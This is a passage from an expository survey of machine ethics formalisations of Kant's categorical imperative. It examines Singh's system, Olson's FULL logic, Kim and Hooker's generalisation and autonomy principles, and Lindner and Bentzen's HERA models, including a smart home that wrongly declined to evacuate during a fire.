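| A duty to do A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B | No | No | Yes |
| The system prohibits acts that not everyone could perform | No | No | Yes |
| The system evaluates maxims instead of bare acts | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | No | No | Yes |

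The plain logic passes none of the eight tests, Kroy's formalisation passes two and Singh's passes all eight. Singh wrote both the tests and the system, programmed Kroy's version for the comparison, and checked the formalisation against the tests while developing it. This is a sensible way to write software, but it makes a perfect score much weaker evidence than it would be on tests someone else had chosen. The sixth test also depends on a design choice, since any system that takes maxims as input passes it.

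None of the tests requires the system to permit an innocent maxim. Three of them check only whether it can prohibit a certain kind of act, so a system that prohibited every maxim would pass them. A test with an innocent maxim, such as one about fetching water for a thirsty patient, would have been a useful addition.

The third and fourth tests are connected. Suppose someone has a duty to do A and a duty not to do A. If separate duties always combine, that person has a single duty to both do A and not do A. The logic allows no duty to do the impossible, so the two original duties cannot both hold. Singh finds it intuitive that duties combine this way, but anyone who believes in real moral dilemmas, such as the one with the two fallen patients, would reject this.

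The last test is harder to meet than the table suggests. On Singh's definition, the mother's maxim fails only if there is no world where all mothers kill their noisy children and she gets sleep. Korsgaard's argument establishes only that she could not be secure, since her own mother might have killed her. There could be a world where she was a quiet baby, grew up, killed her own child and slept. Once well-formedness is repaired, that one world would let her maxim pass. Representing Korsgaard's argument properly would require a goal that includes security, or a definition of effectiveness that covers risk.

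### The tailoring objection

Even a correct implementation would face the old objection that a narrow enough maxim will pass the universal law test. Singh's example is "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If everyone adopted this maxim, only people named John Doe would lie, so trust would survive and the lie would work. The maxim would pass even though John Doe's lie is no better than anyone else's.

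In Singh's system, this exact maxim would not pass, but for an accidental reason. The act is written with a blank for the person who performs it, but the circumstances are not, so "my name is John Doe" becomes a fixed fact about one man. If everyone wills the maxim, then everyone lies whenever that man has that name. The false promise maxim is distorted in the same way. If everyone wills it, then everyone, rich or poor, makes false promises whenever one particular borrower is short of money.

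A designer could correct this by giving the circumstances a gap as well, and John Doe's maxim would then pass. It can pass even without the correction if he moves his name into the act, as in "lie if your name is John Doe".

Singh suggests replying that a person's name is not morally relevant, but concedes that this requires a definition of morally relevant circumstances. Singh considers the lack of a definition a limitation and leaves defining them to future work, perhaps with heuristics for "moral closeness".

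*Formulating Maxims* proposes that maxims should not contain specifics such as names, dates and times. This rules out maxims that name John Doe, much as Gensler's restriction to universal properties did. But he can still describe himself as a left-handed beekeeper with a scar on his chin who is short of money. If few people fit the description, trust survives and the lie still works. Banning more words would not help much, since a combination of ordinary properties can be rare.

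A badly chosen circumstance can also make an innocent maxim fail the test. Singh mentions critics who worry about a maxim with the circumstance "when I am a man", the act of marrying a man and the goal of a shared life with him. They object that if all men did this, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often answer that the circumstance should be "when I love a man", since not all men love men. Choosing that wording requires knowing that people generally marry for love and not simply because of their partner's gender.

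The practical reading still requires this answer. The man's goal is to spend his life with his husband, so he also wills to be alive, and if all men had married men, he might never have been born. Korsgaard uses the same form of argument against the mother who kills her children. Whether it condemns him depends on whether his maxim is worded in terms of his being a man or his being in love, and someone has to make that choice before giving the maxim to Singh's program.

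## The universal law test as a test of what an agent can consistently will

Kant's test concerns what an agent can will, but Singh's system includes little about the will itself. Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, has built a logic centered on the will, called FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic). An agent imagines willing both a maxim and a world where everyone acts on it. The maxim is permissible if the agent can will both without contradiction.

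*Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, which presents the logic, appeared as a preprint in April 2026 and has not gone through peer review. Nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

### The operators and rules of FULL

FULL has four main expressions:

- Does(a, b): agent a does action b.
- Causes(φ, ψ): φ causes ψ, where φ says that an agent does or omits some action.
- Wills(a, φ): agent a wills that φ be true.
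- For(φ, ψ): the maxim "I will do φ in order to achieve ψ".

To will something is to be committed to bringing it about, which is more than wanting it. A maxim in FULL consists of an act and a purpose. Olson left out the circumstances because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

Six rules govern these expressions. As before, ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows from what stands on the left.

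| Rule | In symbols | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Causes(φ, ψ) ⊢ φ → ψ | If an act causes a result and the agent does it, the result comes about. |
| R2 | Wills(a, φ) ⊢ ¬Wills(a, ¬φ) | Nobody wills something and also its opposite. |
| R3 | φ → ψ ⊢ Wills(a, φ) → Wills(a, ψ) | Whoever wills something also wills what it implies. |
| R4 | Wills(a, φ) ⊢ Alive(a) | Only a living agent can will anything. |
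| R5 | For(φ, ψ) ⊢ φ ∧ Wills(a, ψ) | Whoever acts for a purpose does the act and wills the purpose. |
| R6 | For(φ, ψ) ⊢ Causes(φ, ψ) | If someone acts for a purpose, the act causes the purpose. |

The preprint gives a more general version of R4, that willing has some necessary conditions. Olson specifies only one of them, being alive.

### From one maxim to a universal law

Olson's main example is Karli, who makes a false promise to repay her friend Jan in order to get money for travel. Her maxim M is

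For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), Money(karli))

where Money(x) means that x has money to travel. The universal law cannot be that everyone makes a false promise to Jan, so a program has to replace the names with variables. It does this in three steps:

1. Replace the agent's name, and every name that occurs in the purpose, with a variable that means "everyone" or "everything".
2. Replace any other name in the act with a variable that means "someone" or "something".
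3. State that whoever wills the purpose does the act.

Karli is the only person named in the purpose, so Jan becomes "someone". The universal law, written UL(M), is

∀x (Wills(x, Money(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

or "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone".

The test's result depends on how the designer names things. Suppose a care robot discloses Adams's record so that Adams gets treatment. If the record has its own name, such as "file 12", that name is replaced by "something", and under the universal law anyone who wants a patient treated discloses some record, possibly a stranger's. If the designer instead writes "the record of Adams", the law has them disclose the record of the patient they want treated, because Adams also appears in the purpose.

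To test the maxim, the program adds Wills(karli, UL(M)) and Wills(karli, M) to a set of facts Γ. The maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows. Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible if the program cannot prove it permissible.

### The false promise

The proof that Karli's maxim is impermissible uses three background facts:

- B1: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
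- B2: A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

None of these is a moral statement, which is a large part of why the logic appeals to Olson. The designer tells the machine how promises work but not that breaking them is wrong.

1. Karli wills UL(M), by assumption.
2. Karli wills that someone makes a false promise, from line 1 and B1 by R3.
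3. Karli wills that nobody believes promises to repay, from line 2 and B3 by R3.
4. Karli wills that her false promise does not cause her to have travel money, from line 3 and B2 by R3.
5. Karli wills M, by assumption.
6. Karli wills that her false promise does cause her to have travel money, from line 5 by R6 and R3.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, by R2.

Like Singh, Olson adopts the practical reading of Kant's test. Singh defined effectiveness separately, whereas in FULL it follows from the rules for willing and causing, because Karli would have to will that the same promise both works and doesn't work.

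The universal law is unnecessary in this proof, although Olson does not mention this. By R5, Karli's maxim implies that she makes a false promise herself. She therefore wills that someone makes a false promise even if she wills nothing about anyone else, and lines 3 to 7 follow as before. Under B3, a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust, so Karli's promise could never have worked. But people who make false promises usually succeed because most others keep theirs, and Kant's test is meant to rule out that case.

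Olson acknowledges part of this difficulty. Promising survives occasional breaches, but "all" and "some" cannot express this, and Olson plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". If B3 were changed to "people believe promises only if most people keep them", one false promise would no longer stop people from believing promises, and the proof would need the universal law again. The proof would also need a stronger version of B1, since one other person who needs travel money would not be enough to ruin trust.

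### Murder and never helping

In the second case, Karli intends to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, so that she will be hired instead and hold the job securely. The proof takes as background facts that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders you, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli for the same job. Under the universal law, everyone who wants a secure job over someone murders that person, so Karli wills a world in which she is murdered and in which murdering Jan does not secure her the job. By R6 she also wills that murdering Jan does secure it, so the maxim fails. This proof does need the universal law, because Karli's own crime does not imply that anyone murders her.

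In the third case, Karli never helps anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wills time for leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help from others, for example as an infant or when ill.

1. Karli wills that everyone who wills leisure helps nobody, by assumption.
2. Karli wills that nobody helps her, from line 1 and the fact that everyone wills leisure.
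3. Karli wills that she is not alive, from line 2 and the fact that life requires help.
4. Karli wills her maxim, by assumption.
5. Karli wills that she is alive, from line 4, because acting for a purpose involves willing it and only the living can will.
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, by R2.

The contradiction no longer concerns whether the act achieves its purpose. It concerns being alive, which Karli needs for any purpose at all.

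### Perfect and imperfect duties

Kant distinguished two kinds of duty. A perfect duty rules out an act altogether, such as making false promises. An imperfect duty requires people to adopt a general aim, such as helping others, and leaves them some choice about when and how much. Olson ties each kind to a type of contradiction:

- In a contradiction in conception, the agent wills both that the act causes the purpose and that it does not. This gives a perfect duty.
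- In a contradiction in the will, the agent wills both a condition that all willing requires and its opposite. This gives an imperfect duty.

The false promise and the murder are of the first type, and never helping is of the second. Olson notes that Kantians disagree about murder and that the philosopher Barbara Herman places it in the second type.

As printed, these definitions do not separate the two kinds of contradiction, because every impermissible maxim satisfies both. A maxim has a contradiction in conception if the facts and the two willings together imply that the agent wills "the act works" and wills "the act does not work". But FULL contains classical logic, in which a contradiction implies everything. Karli's refusal to help produces a contradiction about being alive, so it also implies that she wills both that her act works and that it does not.

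A designer could classify by the first contradiction that a given proof reaches, but murder would still fall into both classes. If the designer adds the fact that murdered people are not alive, Karli's universal law has her willing her own death, as in the case of never helping. Herman's classification and Olson's would then each have a proof in its favour.

### The surgeon's maxim

Olson contrasts the murder with surgery on a willing patient to save the patient's life. A rule against harm would need an exception for surgery, whereas in FULL the different purpose is supposed to be enough to distinguish the two cases. Operating on patients would still save them if every surgeon did it, so Olson concludes that the surgeon's maxim is permissible.

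That conclusion does not hold if the facts include the reason for operating, that the patient is still in danger. Let M now be the surgeon's maxim, D "the surgeon operates" and S "the patient is safe". The following derivation is not in the preprint but uses only its rules.

1. ¬S, a fact.
2. S → ¬S, from line 1 by propositional logic, since a conditional with a true "then" part is true.
3. M → D, by R5.
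4. M → (D → S), by R6 and R1.
5. M → S, from lines 3 and 4.
6. The surgeon wills M, by assumption.
7. The surgeon wills S, from lines 5 and 6 by R3.
8. The surgeon wills ¬S, from lines 2 and 7 by R3.
9. Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, by R2.

The argument does not depend on surgery or on the universal law. By the same reasoning, any maxim whose purpose is not yet achieved is impermissible. This includes most maxims, since people usually act to achieve something they do not already have.

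The trouble comes from applying R3 to ordinary facts. If ψ is true, then φ → ψ is true for every φ, so anyone who wills anything wills ψ. If ψ is false, the same person wills ¬ψ and so, by R2, does not will ψ. For anyone who wills anything, "a wills ψ" is therefore true exactly when ψ is true. Mally's 1926 axioms for "ought" have the same problem, since they make "it ought to be that ψ" equivalent to ψ.

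Olson describes R3 as a common rule of modal logic. Modal logicians normally apply it only when φ → ψ is a theorem, just as they apply necessitation only to theorems. But with that restriction, the proofs about Karli fail, because B1, B2 and B3 are facts about people, not theorems. At least two other repairs are less drastic than this restriction.

One solution is to add times to the formulas. The patient is in danger on Monday, and the surgeon wills that the patient be safe on Tuesday, which is consistent. This works as long as the facts in Γ do not cover Tuesday. If Γ is a full description of the world and the operation is going to fail, the surgeon again wills something false, and the test implies that it was wrong to operate, however good the chances were. A designer would therefore have to limit Γ to what the surgeon can know beforehand.

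The other repair is to limit R3 to laws, such as "nobody can stay alive without help". The patient's present condition is not a law, so line 8 no longer follows. But the murder proof needs the fact that someone else wants Karli's job, which is not a law either. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* calls this a strong assumption and defends it by arguing that Karli can never be certain she has no competitors. However, she may have no competitors even if she can't be certain of it. A designer who limits R3 to laws therefore has to decide which temporary facts still hold in the imagined world, and FULL has no rule for that.

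Lines 3 to 5 also show that, oddly, everyone in FULL who acts for a purpose achieves it. R5 implies that the act takes place, R6 that it causes the purpose, and R1 that the purpose comes about. Olson explains R6 with a weaker claim, that a rational agent who acts for a purpose must *take* the act to be a cause of it. The agent can be mistaken about this, so the rule should place the causal claim among the things the agent believes or wills instead of among the facts.

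### A duty to help in order to have leisure

FULL has no separate test for obligations. A maxim is obligatory if the opposite act, for the same purpose, is impermissible:

Obl(For(φ, ψ)) means Imp(For(¬φ, ψ))

Never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure, is impermissible. Olson infers that Karli must help someone, but under the formula in the preprint, Karli is obliged to help someone *in order to have time for leisure*, because the definition reverses the act but not the purpose.

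That is a strange duty for a Kantian logic, and Karli may be unable to fulfil it permissibly. By R6, helping for the sake of leisure requires that helping cause leisure. Suppose Γ contains a law that helping people takes up time and does not create any. Willing the maxim then leads to a contradiction, so the maxim is both obligatory and impermissible. Standard deontic logic rules this out with principle D, but FULL has no such principle.

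The definition gives a worse result when combined with the unrestricted R3. If Karli currently has no leisure, "help someone in order to have leisure" and "help nobody in order to have leisure" are both impermissible, because their purpose has not been achieved. Since each is the opposite of the other, both are also obligatory.

Olson's informal account of imperfect duties is closer to Kant. In that account, because of the contradiction, Karli must adopt the end she cannot do without, and so must sometimes help. A formal version could call an act obligatory only if omitting it is impermissible for every purpose. "Karli must help someone" would then mention no purpose. But proving it would require a separate argument for each purpose Karli might have for never helping, or one general argument that covers them all.

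### Proving a permission

A program can show that a maxim is impermissible by finding one contradiction, but to show that a maxim is permissible, it has to establish that no contradiction exists. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if one follows, but may run forever if none does. FULL contains first-order logic, which is undecidable, so no general procedure can compute its verdicts.

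The usual way to prove consistency is to find a model, as Nitpick did for Singh's axioms. This method cannot yet be used for FULL, because Olson presents it only as a system of proof rules and leaves a semantics for willing and intention to later work. The preprint therefore proves three maxims impermissible and none permissible. It explains the surgeon's case in a paragraph but gives no proof.

In practice a programmer would stop the search after a set time. If the program then treats the maxim as consistent, it permits any wrongful maxim whose contradiction takes longer than that to find. If it applies Olson's default instead, it forbids every maxim it could not settle in that time. The programmer can avoid this choice by limiting the program to a fixed, finite list of people, objects and actions and a suitably restricted set of formulas, so that it can check every case.

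### Action plans and the generalisation principle

Hooker and Kim, who rejected the Andersons' reliance on expert intuition, developed a different test of consistency. It appears in a fuller version in Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), *Taking Principles Seriously*. They start from the idea that an action, unlike a mere movement, is something the agent has reasons for. An action plan has the form

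C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

which means that agent a takes the reasons C to justify the act A. The arrow is not an ordinary "if … then", because it records what the agent regards as a justification. When the plan is a rule in a machine, the agent is the person who designed the machine.

A reason cannot depend on who has it. If certain reasons justify an act for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. The generalisation principle therefore requires that I can rationally believe my reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same. In symbols, an action plan satisfies the principle if and only if

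◇ₐ Poss(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Poss means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". Such formulas belong to quantified modal logic, which combines quantifiers with operators for notions like possibility and belief.

Take an ambulance whose designer gives it the rule "if siren and lights will get the ambulance there sooner, use them". With S for the reason and U for the use of siren and lights, the formula becomes

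◇ₐ Poss(∀x (S(x) ⇒ₓ U(x)) ∧ S(a) ∧ U(a))

Kim and colleagues call this a test proposition. It is true if the designer can rationally believe that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip, emergency or not. If most drivers would soon learn to ignore the sirens, the proposition is false and the rule is unethical. A rule that included a medical emergency among its conditions would be more likely to pass.

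The reasons in a plan must be the agent's real ones, stated as generally as possible. In Hooker and Kim's example, an ambulance driver with no patient on board turns on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. Drivers are seldom in exactly that position, so the siren would keep working if they all did this. But he would also use it if he were late to collect his children from day care. His real reason is that it is important to be on time, and a plan based on that reason fails the test.

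This requirement deals with tailored maxims better than a ban on names does. A man who would still lie for money if he had a different name, kept no bees or had no scar cannot cite any of those facts as a reason. But the verdict now depends on what the agent would do in other situations. For a machine, reading the code is not enough to reach a verdict, since a rule that mentions beekeepers really does apply only to beekeepers. One also has to know why the designer wrote the rule that way.

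The word "possible" causes a more technical problem. It is physically possible, though very unlikely, for every driver in a city to go on yielding to sirens that are nearly always false alarms. The ambulance rule therefore passes the test if "possible" is read literally. So does Kim and colleagues' other example, a plan to steal from shops, because shopkeepers could fail to install alarms. The formula gives the intended verdicts only if "possible" means something like "reasonably likely".

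Yet elsewhere Kim and colleagues rely on the weaker meaning. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. They hold that braking does not wrong the driver behind, because it is possible to brake without causing a collision, "even if this is improbable". If an improbable outcome is enough to clear the braking driver, it should also clear the thief. If the formula included a threshold of likelihood, both cases would need probability estimates, and the verdict on braking would depend on how close the second car was.

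### The autonomy principle

Even a plan that everyone could adopt may interfere with what other people have decided to do. The autonomy principle forbids an action plan if the agent cannot rationally regard it as consistent with another person's ethical action plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Suppose a's plan is C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) and b's plan is D(b) ⇒_b B(b). The two are consistent if

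◇ₐ Poss(A(a) ∧ B(b)) ∨ ¬□ₐ Poss(C(a) ∧ D(b))

where □ₐ means "rationality requires a to believe that". So either a can rationally believe that both acts can happen together, or a can rationally believe that the reasons for them cannot both apply.

In the main example, b intends to cross the street to catch a bus if no cars are coming. A car is coming, b does not notice it, and a pulls b back.

- b's plan: I want to catch the bus, the stop is across the street and no cars are coming ⇒ I cross.
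- a's plan: a car is coming and b is about to cross ⇒ I stop b.

The acts are incompatible, since b cannot both cross and be held back. But b's reasons include "no cars are coming" and a's include "a car is coming", so the two sets of reasons can never apply together. This makes the second half of the formula true, so a does not violate b's autonomy even though a uses force. If a had pulled b back from an empty street, both sets of reasons could have applied, and a would have violated b's autonomy.

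Hooker and Kim treat consent the same way. Suppose a machine reports patients who refuse a medicine, and the hospital then withdraws some of their privileges. If the machine reports only patients who agreed to this in advance, its reasons include "the patient has consented". To be rational, a patient who skips the medicine and still plans to use the privileges must make that plan conditional on not having consented. The machine's reasons and the patient's cannot both hold, so the report is not a violation.

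This argument assumes the plan a rational patient would have. A real patient may have forgotten the agreement and plan to sit in the garden after lunch. A machine that compared its rule with plans it had learned from observing patients would find a conflict, which it could remove only by using the idealised plan instead.

Kim and colleagues derive the principle from the universality of reasons. If I interfere with your plans for certain reasons, you could have the same reasons to interfere with mine. I would then endorse interference with my own plans, and so decide not to do what I decide to do. But there is no contradiction in accepting that others may sometimes stop you. A chess player decides to win and accepts that the opponent will try to prevent it. Kim and colleagues could answer that the players have consented, but then consent explains why the interference is acceptable, and the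 supposed contradiction has disappeared.

The principle is also hard to apply when people compete. Suppose two nurses, each with a patient in cardiac arrest, reach for the ward's only defibrillator. Each plans to take it if it is free and her patient needs it. Both nurses' reasons apply, but only one can take it, so each plan interferes with the other. Interfering with an unethical plan is allowed, and Kim and colleagues define "unethical" recursively, in terms of interference with other plans that are not unethical. This definition does not settle a symmetrical case, because either nurse's plan is acceptable if the other's is not. Adding "and nobody else is reaching for it" to both plans would remove the conflict, but then neither patient would get the defibrillator.

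A third principle, which Kim and colleagues take from utilitarianism, selects the plan with the highest expected utility among those that satisfy the other two. All three principles are only necessary conditions, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) add in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that they may not be sufficient even together. In FULL, by contrast, any maxim that passes the test is permissible.

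### What each test asks of the facts

Both approaches keep moral judgements out of the facts. Olson's background facts concern what people want and what causes what. Kim and colleagues make the separation more explicit by using ethics to determine which test proposition has to be true and observation to determine whether it is. The two approaches differ, though, in what they settle by logic and what they settle by evidence.

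In FULL, a designer supplies general statements such as B2 and B3, from which the logic derives what would happen if everyone adopted the maxim. Each step can be inspected, which is how one can tell that B3 is too strict. Kim and colleagues say that they borrow logical notation without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics. Their account does not derive "drivers would ignore the siren" from simpler facts, so someone has to find out whether it is true, for instance by surveying people or using machine learning.

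John Hooker describes how this might work in a position paper that Nerode and Liu (2024) published in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*. The AI system contains only its action plans. A separate system puts each plan into the formula to obtain a test proposition, which it evaluates offline before the plan is used. Hooker adds that exceptions do not require nonmonotonic logic, because the formula assesses an act together with its reasons, and the reasons can be as specific as the situation demands. The designer still has to include every condition that matters in those reasons. For example, if ambulances may use their sirens only in emergencies, the emergency has to be among the reasons in the plan.

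In both systems, an agent that lacks relevant facts can be permitted to do more than a well-informed one, unless the designer adds a duty to find out. If Γ does not include B3, no contradiction about promises follows, and FULL counts Karli's false promise as permissible. Olson's cautious default makes no difference, because the absence of a contradiction already proves the permission. Similarly, a designer who does not know how drivers respond to sirens can rationally believe that they will keep yielding, so the ambulance rule passes the generalisation test.

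These facts are also hard to observe. For the braking driver, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker think physics settles the matter and see little point in asking people's opinions. But the generalisation principle usually requires a fact about a situation that has never occurred. A machine-learning system trained on ordinary traffic, where sirens nearly always mean an emergency, has no examples of how drivers respond in a city where every ambulance uses its siren all day. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. The owners know the trade, but they would be predicting their response to a situation they have not been in.

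## Causes, means and intentions

In a well-known puzzle, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch the tram to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Either act kills one person and saves five, yet many people accept the first and reject the second. A logic that records only who lives and who dies cannot distinguish the two acts, so it must also represent what causes what and what the agent is trying to achieve.

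In FULL, a designer writes down causal laws as premises. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a Python library, instead derives causes from a model of the situation. It also supplies the ethical judgements in JUNO, the agent that uses guard formulas to adapt to changing contexts.

### Causal agency models

HERA's treatment of double effect goes back to Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark, who applied the doctrine to a dilemma from Alan Winfield's robot experiments. Bentzen reduced the question of whether an action is permitted to whether a certain formula is true in a model. The model has six main parts:

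- **Actions:** what the agent can do. Exactly one action is true in each situation.
- **Background facts:** circumstances the agent does not control, such as a fire.
- **Consequences:** everything whose truth depends on the actions and the background.
- **Mechanisms:** one rule for each consequence, which determines whether it comes about.
- **Utilities:** a number for each action, background fact and consequence.
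- **Intentions:** a list of which consequences the agent intends by each action.

Suppose someone presses a switch in order to read. The mechanisms are

light_on := press ∧ ¬bulb_broken

can_read := light_on

where := means "is true exactly when". Mechanisms may not run in a circle, so once the designer has specified the action and the background facts, the program can work out every consequence in turn.

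HERA uses the "but-for" test of causation. An event y causes φ, written y ⤳ φ, if y and φ are both true and φ would have been false but for y. To check whether φ would have been false, the program intervenes on the model by setting y to false, ignoring any mechanism for y, and recalculating whatever depends on y.

If the bulb is intact and the switch is pressed, light_on ⤳ can_read holds, because the person can't read once the program sets light_on to false. The program leaves the bulb intact when it does this, because an intervention changes only what follows from an event, not its causes. By contrast, somebody who found the light off after pressing the switch would infer that the bulb had broken.

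### Treating people as means and as ends

Kant's formula of humanity, another version of the categorical imperative, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned this requirement into a test that HERA can run. They present it as a reconstruction of Kant's central ideas, without claiming that it is the correct interpretation.

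Their model has no utilities. It lists the people who matter morally, including the agent, and the goals of each action. It also records whom each action or consequence affects, and whether the effect is positive or negative. The definitions are:

- **End:** an action treats p as an end if at least one of its goals affects p positively and none affects p negatively.
- **Means, Reading 1:** an action treats p as a means if it causes something that affects p, and that thing causes one of the action's goals.
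- **Means, Reading 2:** an action treats p as a means if it causes anything that affects p.

An action is permitted if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means:

∀p (Means(p) → End(p))

The two readings give different verdicts on switching the tram. On Reading 1, the bystander does not use the person on the side track as a means, because that person's death does nothing to save the five. On Reading 2, the bystander does, because switching the tram causes the death. Switching is therefore permitted on Reading 1 and forbidden on Reading 2, as Bentzen and Lindner (2017) explain in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. They leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

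In one of their cases, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. The mechanisms are alice_happy := give_flowers and celia_happy := alice_happy, and Bob's only goal is celia_happy.

1. Giving the flowers causes Alice to be happy, which affects her positively.
2. Alice's happiness causes Celia's happiness, which is Bob's goal.
3. So Bob treats Alice as a means, from lines 1 and 2.
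4. Bob's only goal does not affect Alice, so he does not treat her as an end.
5. So giving the flowers is forbidden, from lines 3 and 4.

Everyone in this case is better off, and both utilitarianism and double effect would permit the gift. Lindner and Bentzen nevertheless call it immoral and treat this verdict as a distinctive feature of Kant's principle. Bob may give Alice the flowers if he adds her happiness to his goals. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the principle is demanding. It requires a taxi passenger to have the driver's earnings among their goals, and a person fighting off a murderer to aim to keep the murderer out of jail.

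For a machine, the requirement may be too easy to meet, because its goals are whatever the designer lists. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping the money forever. That goal affects Alice negatively, so the loan is forbidden. But a designer could instead make "Bob has money" the goal, list Alice's loss as a separate consequence, and add the goal that Alice enjoys a chat with Bob. Alice still never gets her money back, but one goal now affects her positively and none affects her negatively, so the loan is permitted on both readings.

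Dennis and colleagues tried the test in JUNO's smart home, which can switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. If a parent wants to wrap presents, the home switches the console on, because the children benefit from that goal. If the parent wants to watch television, the home leaves the console off, even in the evening, when the children are allowed to play and would enjoy it.

Users also had difficulty specifying the goals of each action. JUNO therefore uses one list of goals for the whole system and counts an item on the list as a goal of any action that causes it. This is easier for users, but it blurs the distinction the test relies on. If the children's enjoyment were on the list, it would become a goal of switching on the console, and the parent could watch television after all.

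### The duty to help, and wasted talent

The definitions so far cover what Kant called strict duties. Lindner and Bentzen also consider his wider duties, such as helping others. Alice is drowning, and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. The mechanism is

drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue

Refraining is permitted on both readings. Bob has no goal in refraining, so he does not use Alice to achieve one. Refraining also does not cause her to drown, because "refrain" does not appear in the mechanism and setting it to false changes nothing.

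On Reading 2, this verdict depends on how the designer writes the mechanism. Since Bob always does exactly one of the two things, one could equally write

drown := accident ∧ refrain

The two formulas agree in every situation the model allows. But with the second, setting "refrain" to false saves Alice, so refraining causes her to drown and is forbidden.

To represent the duty to help, Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing benefits Alice and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob must rescue her. But the principle ignores how much each person gains. If Bob could cheer up two friends by waving to them instead of rescuing Alice, he would have to wave. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible further condition, to protect as many people as possible from harmful circumstances, which would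 favour the rescue, but they do not say which condition takes priority. The principle is also stricter than Kant's imperfect duties, since it leaves Bob a choice only when permitted actions tie for benefiting the most people.

The formalisation cannot handle another of Kant's examples. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thought that people like Bob have a duty to develop their talents. In the model, Bob's laziness uses nobody as a means, and the goal of either choice benefits only Bob. Adding an audience that enjoyed his paintings would give the right verdict for the wrong reason, because Kant considered developing one's talents a duty to oneself. Lindner and Bentzen leave the case unsolved.

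The case of a man who has his leg amputated to survive shows how Kant's formula of humanity differs from the doctrine of double effect. The amputation harms him, but the goal benefits him, so the formula permits it. The doctrine of double effect, taken strictly, forbids the amputation because it never allows a harmful means.

### The smart home and the five conditions

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the model that led the smart home not to evacuate during a fire. Its mechanisms are:

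- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
- people_leave := evacuate ∧ people_can_see
- people_safe := people_leave ∨ ¬danger

The lights being on has a utility of −1, and people's safety has a utility of 10. The model includes no other utilities, so we assume the rest are 0. We also assume there is danger whenever there is a fire. The intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave, and that of turning on the lights is that the lights are on.

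If there is a fire at night, the home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Only doing both gets people out. In the model, doing both is a single action, which presumably has the intended consequences of its two parts. The table shows whether this action meets the five conditions of double effect, first with the printed utilities and then after the repair that Dennis and Fisher favour, which moves the −1 from the lights to the electricity they use.

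| Condition | Printed model | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action itself is not bad | Holds: 0 | Holds: 0 |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Fails: the lights being on is intended and has −1 | Holds: both intended consequences have 0 |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | Fails: people leaving has 0 and the lights have −1 | Fails: both have 0 |
| 4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Fails: without the lights, people would not be safe | Holds: using electricity does not cause safety |
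| 5. The total is positive | Holds: 10 − 1 = 9 | Holds: 10 − 1 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher blame only the fourth condition, but the second and third also fail. The third still fails after their repair because the model does not list safety as an intended consequence of anything. The same condition also forbids the home from evacuating in daylight, when nobody needs the lights. A designer would have to add safety to the intended consequences as well as move the electricity.

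The full program may already have done this. If it inferred intentions from a general goal of safety, as JUNO does for the Kantian test, it would treat safety, but not the lights, as intended. Only the fourth condition would then fail, as Dennis and Fisher report. JUNO's 2021 default model already listed electricity as a separate item, so the repair was available in the same project.

The printed formulas are stricter than the sentences that explain them. In words, the second condition allows intended consequences with a utility of 0, but the formula requires every intended consequence to have a utility above 0. The repaired home would fail the formula unless someone removed the lights and people leaving from its intentions or gave them positive utilities. The formula for the fourth condition bans bad consequences that cause neutral ones, as well as those that cause good ones. With the original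 utilities, the home could never turn on the lights to help people see in the dark, even without a fire, because being able to see has a utility of 0.

The fifth condition has a different weakness, because it adds up every consequence that is true after the action, including those the action did not cause. On a night without a fire, people are safe anyway, so turning on the lights for no reason scores 10 − 1 = 9 and meets the condition, although it leaves things worse than before.

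Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against relying on approval by stakeholders, the people a system affects. Some designers claim that if stakeholders approve an explicit list of values and priorities, the system is correct by construction and needs no further checking. Here, each statement in the model looks reasonable by itself, yet the developers admit that they had not fully understood the conditions of double effect. The extra failures in the published example strengthen Dennis and Fisher's argument, since even a written diagnosis of the error left them out.

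Dennis and Fisher would still test such a system on scenarios with an agreed answer. They suggest that a smart home that learns its users' values could keep repeating these tests while it runs and warn people when those values conflict with standard ethics.

### Double effect in a modal calculus

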